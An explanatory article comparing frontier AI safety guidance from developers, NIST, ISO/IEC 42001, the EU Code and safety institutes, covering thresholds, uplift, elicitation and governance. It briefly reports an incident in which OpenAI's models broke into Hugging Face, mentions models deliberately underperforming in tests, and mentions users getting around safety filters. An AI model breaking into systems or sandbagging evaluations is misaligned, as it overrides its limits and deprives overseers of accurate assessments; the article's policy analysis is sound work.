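# How safety guidance for frontier AI differs between developers, standards bodies, the EU and safety institutes

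## What the guidance documents are and the terms they share

Safety guidance for frontier AI is the set of policies, standards and codes on how companies should test their most capable models for severe risks and protect the public from those risks. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The guidance comes from the companies themselves, standards bodies, the European Union and government safety institutes. They reason along similar lines but disagree on when a model counts as dangerous, how to test it and what protection it then needs.

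Suppose a developer's staff tell management that a new model may help a novice make a biological weapon, and ask what the company must do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced this problem in 2025. Each put extra protections on new models because its own tests could not rule out that kind of help, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

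The answer depends on which document management consults. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists protections the company plans to maintain or improve, including filters on the model's use, exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for people who find ways around the filters. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy the model while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer consults risk levels it defined beforehand and commits to keeping the risk acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework set no danger level for biology. A company that follows them assigns responsibilities, chooses its own criteria and documents how it applied them. A safety institute may offer to test the model and share its findings, but the developer makes the decision.

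### Who writes the guidance and what force it has

| Guidance | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer frameworks | The company | The company itself | Voluntary in origin; California now requires large developers to have one | Company staff and board, plus outside reviewers where the company admits them |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it |
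| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Any organisation that builds, supplies or uses AI | Voluntary; certifiable | Private certification auditors |
| EU Code of Practice (safety and security chapter) | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market | Voluntary; one route to compliance with the EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office |
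| Safety institute advice | Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developers and governments | Advisory | The institute, on models that developers share with it |

"Voluntary" means different things for the EU Code and the NIST framework. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter called the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and developers may show compliance in other ways, but the underlying obligations are legally binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information, inspect models or recall them was due to start a year later. The NIST framework has no comparable statute behind it.

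Anthropic still describes its policy as a voluntary framework. But California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company must now have a framework, though it keeps wide freedom over the content.

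The guidance is weakest on verification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developer frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can still build a dangerous model. The standard governs how an organisation runs its processes, and risk management is only one part of that, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). Safety institutes have depended on access that developers choose to give. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*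 (2024).

The documents in the table can also overlap. OpenAI lists ISO 42001, the NIST framework and frontier safety laws among the influences on its document, so a company policy may contain parts of several other documents.

### The chain of reasoning, with a crossword

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) set out a sequence that most later frontier guidance follows in some form: assess the risk, set thresholds in advance, commit to protections at each threshold, reassess the remaining risk, and prepare to pause if the protections are not ready. The government did not mandate any of these steps.

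A company about to release a chatbot begins with a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the model to some harm. For example, people who cannot solve cryptic clues might use the chatbot to flood a newspaper's weekly cryptic crossword contest, which has a cash prize, with correct entries, and the honest solvers might give up. The company uses this path to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which stronger protections become necessary. In this example, the chatbot reaches the threshold when it enables a beginner to finish the prize crossword in one evening.

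For the evaluation, the company recruits 40 beginners, gives the chatbot to 20 of them and leaves the other 20 with a dictionary and a search engine. Thirteen people finish with the chatbot and two without it. The company judges that the model has crossed the threshold, so it adds a safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the risk. Here the safeguard is a filter that detects the current week's clues and blocks discussion of them until the contest closes. The company then tests again with 20 new beginners, who try to get past the filter by rewording the clues. Four finish, two more than in the group without the chatbot. The danger from those two extra finishers is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Somebody then has to decide whether to release the chatbot, improve the filter and test again, or hold the model back. The decision will be much more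 credible if the company said beforehand how many extra finishers it would tolerate.

Thirteen finishers out of 20 is a measure of capability, but the risk to the contest also depends on other things, such as how many readers want to cheat and how much damage each cheat does. Traditional risk management combines likelihood and severity to get a level of risk, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developer frameworks seldom explain how a test result translates into either. The standards do set out a careful procedure for getting from evidence to a level of risk, but they name no particular danger to look for.

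### Uplift, baselines and elicitation

The experiment with the 40 beginners measures uplift: how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated set of other tools. That set of tools is the baseline. In the simplest form,

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline tools

which for the crossword gives 65% − 10%, or 55 percentage points. Now suppose a rival's chatbot is already on sale, and the company lets the comparison group use it. Twelve of those 20 people finish, and the uplift falls to five points. The model is exactly as capable as before.

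The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Both baselines are fixed. If a baseline is instead updated as new models come out, each model can look harmless because it is only slightly better than the last, even though many slight improvements can add up to a large one.

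There is still a serious argument for the moving comparison, because one company's refusal protects almost nobody if equivalent help is freely available elsewhere. This argument relies on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including from competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues note that OpenAI uses the term explicitly and that Microsoft's framework relies on the idea, and they recommend that anyone who uses it name the baseline. Without a stated baseline, "low marginal risk" could describe a safe model or a dangerous one released when similarly dangerous models are already available.

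Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. For example, a chatbot may answer crossword clues poorly when given them one at a time, but would solve the whole puzzle if allowed to make several attempts and check the crossing letters. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is. On its policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations under the first version of the policy lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, which seems right, since no tester can show that they have tried everything.

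Filters help only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, can run a copy without the filters. Several documents grade protection against this by the security levels of RAND, a US research organisation, which run from SL1 to SL5 according to the attacker a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
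- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations
- SL5: those same organisations when the theft is a top priority

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry apply security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons.

### From one company's policy to law

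METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Signatories would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged the residual risk to be below those thresholds, and would not develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation could bring the risk that low. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the commitments.

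That last promise is strong, but each company sets the thresholds that trigger it. Signatories were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which it is used, as long as someone could assess whether a model had breached it. The text therefore allowed much of the later variety among frameworks.

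Compliance was uneven. By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. METR's list did not include the other six: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

Legislators also drew on developers' frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian law and the EU Code, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. A week later, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the company asked for a US federal framework built on the state laws, with CAISI as the main federal institution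 for frontier safety. Most risk management in the field was still voluntary, however, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed it in February.

### Three causes of a difference

Two documents may differ because the science is unsettled, because their authors have different incentives, or because they serve different purposes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also sorts problems by cause. It distinguishes between a lack of expert consensus, a poor fit between AI practice and established risk management, and poor implementation of measures that people agree on. It has no separate category for incentives, though they could explain much of the poor implementation.

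The science of testing AI models for risk is unsettled. In 2023 the UK government doubted that anyone could define a set of tests that would detect every identified risk reliably enough. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it still could not specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Careful organizations can therefore set different thresholds in good faith, and better evidence should bring those thresholds closer together.

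Incentives are harder to see from the text. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a real collective action problem, but it is also a convenient argument for a company that would lose business by pausing.

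OpenAI's two frameworks show how one company can define risk differently in documents with different purposes. The one written for regulators defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may use other definitions of catastrophic risk, because that framework is meant to advance the science and reflect the company's own evolving practice.

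It is hard to tell why a threshold is vague. A developer may not know where to set it, or may want to stay free to decide later, and the wording could be identical in both cases. One partial check is to see whether authors with no model to sell, such as safety institute staff, are just as vague on the same point.

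## The developers' own frameworks and the case for self-set rules

The companies' first argument for writing their own rules is that they know their models best. They have the unreleased versions, the records of how staff use them and the results of failed experiments. Much of this evidence is private, as METR found in autumn 2026 when Anthropic gave it extensive data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. A legislator would know less than METR did. But the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, and it is also hard for outsiders to check rules that a company bases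 on private evidence.

Speed also matters because models change quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks with many steps. Anthropic supported a trial in a biology laboratory to help assess how dangerous its models were, but found that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. A company can at least rewrite its own rules quickly. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, readers noticed that its threshold for automated AI research had two possible meanings. Anthropic clarified the threshold five weeks later, and by July 8 the policy had reached version 3.4.

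Quick revision can also loosen a rule. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had missed its three-month deadline for a round of evaluations by three days, and its next policy allowed six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. In May 2025, the month it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Both explanations are plausible, but in each case Anthropic relaxed a rule it had to meet itself, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

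Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its own ASL-3 standard. The company also hoped that rivals would copy the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes how this "Race to the Top" works in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This account comes from an interested party, but OpenAI did publish a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

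Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company has most influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. Anthropic also does not argue that companies should govern themselves indefinitely. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. The case for self-set rules is therefore strongest if they are used to test rules that could later become law.

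### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers released models and some that only staff use. The company's experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. They also have to explain why the benefits justify the risks.

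The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. This extra check is sensible because a developer could easily abuse the argument that its rivals are doing the same thing anyway.

The reports are detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes a section on the limits of the argument and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the whole assessment.

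In April 2026 the Trust, the most independent check in the system, gained the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But the board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026) examines the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

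Staff are another check. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, though before July 2026 the policy promised it to everyone with regular clearance. Employees can also report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were good.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, starts with criteria for which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, and if it is new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement on this basis. It keeps other concerns, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, on a separate research list.

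Each tracked danger has two levels. A model at the High level could widen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open entirely new routes, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

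OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on September 1, 2026, when it gave Astra that rating for cyberattack risk (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited early evidence of Astra's abilities and an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was already revising its framework at that point, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so it was changing its rules while deciding the hardest case yet to arise under them. A company should update its rules when it learns something important, but outsiders need to compare the old and new versions to know whether the case influenced the changes.

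The staff who apply the rules also matter. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests to check whether models are approaching these levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one of the levels for misuse, the company prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google's internal governance bodies then judge that argument. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, a further set for the company to monitor.

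| Company | Main documents | Who decides | Who else can block the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report, internal criticism and any outside comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role in the case |
| OpenAI | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Chief executive or a designated deputy, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Board |
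| Google DeepMind | Safety case | Google's internal governance bodies | Nobody outside Google |

The same parts recur across the industry. METR's December 2025 comparison covered the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It looked at nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
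- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- full elicitation during evaluations
- the timing and frequency of evaluations
- accountability
- a process for updating the policy

A list like this helps find gaps, but it can't show how firm a promise is. Anthropic's policy had conditions for halting development both before and after February 2026, so a reader with a checklist could tick the same box each time, even though the promises were very different.

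### Why Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This naturally read as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. GovAI points out that the old promise had never been absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

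Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem of one developer pausing alone. The argument depends on factual claims that Anthropic made when it published the revision. It said that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the higher levels in place. RAND had said that its top security level was not currently achievable and would probably need help from the national security community.

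The thresholds were also much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain results persuaded few people.

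Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem for any framework in which a company evaluates its own models and is burdened by a bad result.

The timing makes this more than a theoretical worry. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one and dropped that requirement. In Anthropic's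 defence, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports on future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

The revision also moved security at RAND's SL4 from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. As GovAI explains, Anthropic's default used to be a high level of future protection, which it could lower if rivals did less. The default is now lower, and Anthropic will go higher only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The revision kept the safeguards already in place.

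In return Anthropic added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to build an in-house method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific, and Anthropic had said beforehand how it would judge success, but it also judged the result itself.

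### GovAI's criticisms and its change of mind

GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first, mainly because they worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old wording, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have clearly broken a promise and drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have been costly to the company. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

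They also thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything extra in return. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe its promise to pause was binding.

GovAI's view improved when it considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but Anthropic believed this would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and later used the footnote, but then it would have had a reason to argue that any extra risk was small, even when it wasn't. GovAI preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more. It also valued the coverage of models used only inside the company, and a new commitment to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards when they cost about the same.

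This is persuasive up to a point, but GovAI gives the first option little weight mainly because it already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Readers who took the old promise seriously have lost more than GovAI has.

Several of GovAI's criticisms were suggestions, and Anthropic has since acted on some of them. GovAI said that a company that blames collective action problems should push harder for regulation, and Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits. GovAI also wanted minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals. Anthropic has not promised a minimum, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens who moved earlier. Finally, GovAI objected that Anthropic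 was largely assessing itself, because the policy required external review only in narrow circumstances. That requirement has barely changed, but Anthropic brought in METR anyway, and METR disagreed with the company on an important point.

### The first big threshold under the new policy

Anthropic and METR disagreed about automated AI research. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, driven at least partly by AI doing the research. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's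 report implied a factor of 1.97. Because this is so close to two, whether the models crossed the threshold depends as much on how the acceleration is measured as on the models themselves. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

On November 10, five days after METR's review came out, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, which is sensible because a faster trend shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders haven't seen the forecast, so they can't check it, and METR listed forecasts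 for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

Once this threshold is met, the policy commits Anthropic to recording all its critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also requires external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. It requires a delay only in certain competitive situations.

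On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

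This is good evidence for the developers' claim that a company can act responsibly without a rule forcing it to. It is weaker evidence for the frameworks themselves, because Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause or resume whenever it sees fit. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so the announcement didn't obviously hurt the business. Critics had wanted more. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and protesters had called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI without human guidance.

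After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model this way.

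## NIST and ISO standards and the case for managing risk without fixed danger levels

NIST and the committees behind ISO/IEC 42001 mostly don't set specific numbers like Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, and leave them to each organisation.

There are good reasons for a standard not to set fixed danger levels. Lists of dangerous abilities need frequent revision, as Anthropic found with its threshold for automated research, whereas the instruction to choose a limit, write it down and test against it applies as well to this year's models as to the chatbots of 2023. The right limit also depends on the setting. The same model may draft adverts for one customer and advise on drug doses for another, and an error rate that is harmless in adverts could kill people when the model advises on doses.

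A process is also easier to audit. An auditor with no training in biology can check whether a company set its limit before testing, who approved it, and whether anyone acted on the result, but judging whether a model would really help a terrorist takes rare expertise and sometimes secret information.

Measurement is the other difficulty. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game or oversimplify existing measures. Any danger level NIST had fixed in 2023 would have relied on tests that few people trusted. Almost three years later, Bengio and colleagues still found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking a model's capabilities to it. But a company with a model to release still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it has a stake in that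 decision.

### One model through NIST's four functions

Congress directed NIST to write the framework, which divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Organisations may pick the parts that suit them rather than treat the functions as a checklist. Suppose a developer applies all four to a new model that is unusually good at biology.

Govern covers the whole organisation. The developer assigns roles, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them safely. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The developer also decides how much risk management each system needs, based on its own risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

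Under Map, staff describe who will use the model, what for, what could go wrong, and how likely and how large each impact would be. They write down that a novice might use the model to plan a biological attack. They also record the company's tolerance. For example, the company might accept an uplift of up to ten percentage points on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Map ends with a first decision on whether to go ahead.

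Measure is the testing stage. The developer starts with the most serious risks and records any that it cannot measure. NIST wants outside assessors, or at least staff who did not build the system, to take part regularly. In the test, 34% of novices complete the tasks with the model and 20% with a search engine, so the uplift is 14 percentage points. This exceeds the tolerance of ten points, so the model does not meet one of NIST's outcomes for this stage, which is that residual risk stays within the tolerance.

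In the Manage function, the company responds to a risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. This developer adds filters, tests again and measures an uplift of eight points. It then documents the residual risk and releases the model with a procedure for switching it off.

A rival that got the same 14 points from an equally capable model, but had set its tolerance at 20, could release its model without filters and would have followed the four functions just as faithfully. NIST acknowledges that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should use the limits in law or in their sector's rules where these exist, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

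The framework's one firm instruction is that if catastrophic risks are present, severe harms are occurring or significant harms are imminent, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which no longer promises a pause. But NIST does not define a catastrophic risk or say how likely one must be, so the rival could decide that its 14 points do not require it to stop.

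NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where the problems of setting a risk tolerance remain unsolved. This counts against using its framework for frontier AI, where help with biological weapons looks like one such case. NIST adds that the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives, and it left whether the framework works to future evaluations.

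### What the Generative AI Profile adds on weapons and cyberattacks

A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector, technology or use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, covers models that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks, from invented facts to environmental damage, two of which overlap with the developers' frameworks.

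One risk is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the draft that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) reviewed in June 2024, the name of this category mentioned only information. The final version, released in July, calls the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and warns that specialised biological design tools may help people design new harmful agents in ways that chatbots cannot. The other risk is to information security, which includes attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data or compromising the confidentiality of model weights.

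Parts of the profile soon became outdated. NIST cited research in which chatbots gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond a search engine. Within about a year, three leading developers could no longer rule out that their models would give more serious help. NIST had also deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This is defensible for a document meant to rest on evidence, but the evidence was about the models of early 2024.

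The recommended actions have held up better, which is a point in favour of the standards bodies' argument. NIST suggests that organisations:

- set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and review them when approving a release
- write a test plan and a response policy for weapons and cyber capabilities before developing a highly capable model
- plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable
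- involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks
- commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk
- protect whistleblowers who report a well-supported danger to the public

This list contains most of the parts of a developer framework. NIST warns against judging a model's capabilities from narrow or anecdotal tests, which is close to the developers' worry about weak elicitation. But it doesn't set thresholds, so the developer with a ten-point limit and the rival with a 20-point limit could both satisfy every item on the list. CAISI, which is part of NIST, gives more specific advice on misuse.

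The profile also gives weapons less space than readers might expect, given their severity. The public working group that informed the profile concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and tracing AI-made content, and a large share of the profile's actions concern tracing.

### The revision that the White House asked for

The US AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a NIST notice above the current text. Slides from March by NIST (2026) list the revision alongside other tasks from the plan, including national security evaluations of AI models and technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as "being revised" and still offers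 it for download.

The requested deletions would affect, for example, the part of Govern on workforce diversity. They would not change the guidance on risk tolerance, the instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present, or anything on weapons. NIST had already planned a formal review with outside input by 2028, which would be a more natural time to reconsider danger levels.

NIST keeps adding guidance on process. Much of the newest material refers to "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use that term for AI. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people discussed how to handle AI attacks, misuse and malfunctions. NIST's possible next steps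 include resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, users and the businesses that deploy the models.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what an auditor checks

Nobody certifies compliance with the NIST framework, but ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is written for certification. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Many companies already have similar systems for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

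The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation defines the scope of the system and the people it affects (clause 4), gets its leadership to adopt an AI policy (5), plans how to deal with risks (6), provides skilled staff and documentation (7), carries out the plans (8), audits and reviews itself (9), and corrects what went wrong (10) before starting the cycle again.

Clause 6 matters most for the biology model. The developer must set criteria for which risks are acceptable and assess risks by a method that gives consistent, comparable results. It then chooses its safeguards and compares them with Annex A, a list of 38 controls in nine groups. The controls cover subjects such as the AI life cycle, data, information for users, and relations with suppliers and customers. The developer can leave out a control if it explains why in a document called the Statement of Applicability. Management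 then approves the plan and accepts the risk that remains.

The standard also requires an AI system impact assessment, in which the developer considers how the model's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. Misuse clearly includes a biological attack. This requirement is a strength, because ordinary corporate risk management is mostly about harm to the company. The developer must document the assessment and use it when assessing risk, but the standard sets no level of harm at which the developer must stop.

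| Decision about the biology model | NIST asks for | ISO/IEC 42001 asks for | The company supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | A documented risk tolerance | Risk criteria | The ten-point limit |
| How to test | Suitable metrics, starting with the worst risks | A consistent, repeatable method | The tasks, the novices and the baseline |
| Which safeguards to use | A response to each high-priority risk | Controls checked against Annex A | The filters |
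| Whether to release | A decision on whether to proceed | Management's acceptance of the residual risk | The decision |

A company seeking certification hires a certification body, as ISO does not issue certificates itself. The certification body usually reads the documents first and then checks whether staff work as the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It confirms that the management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope, but not that any model is safe, that the risk criteria are strict enough or that the auditor tested any model.

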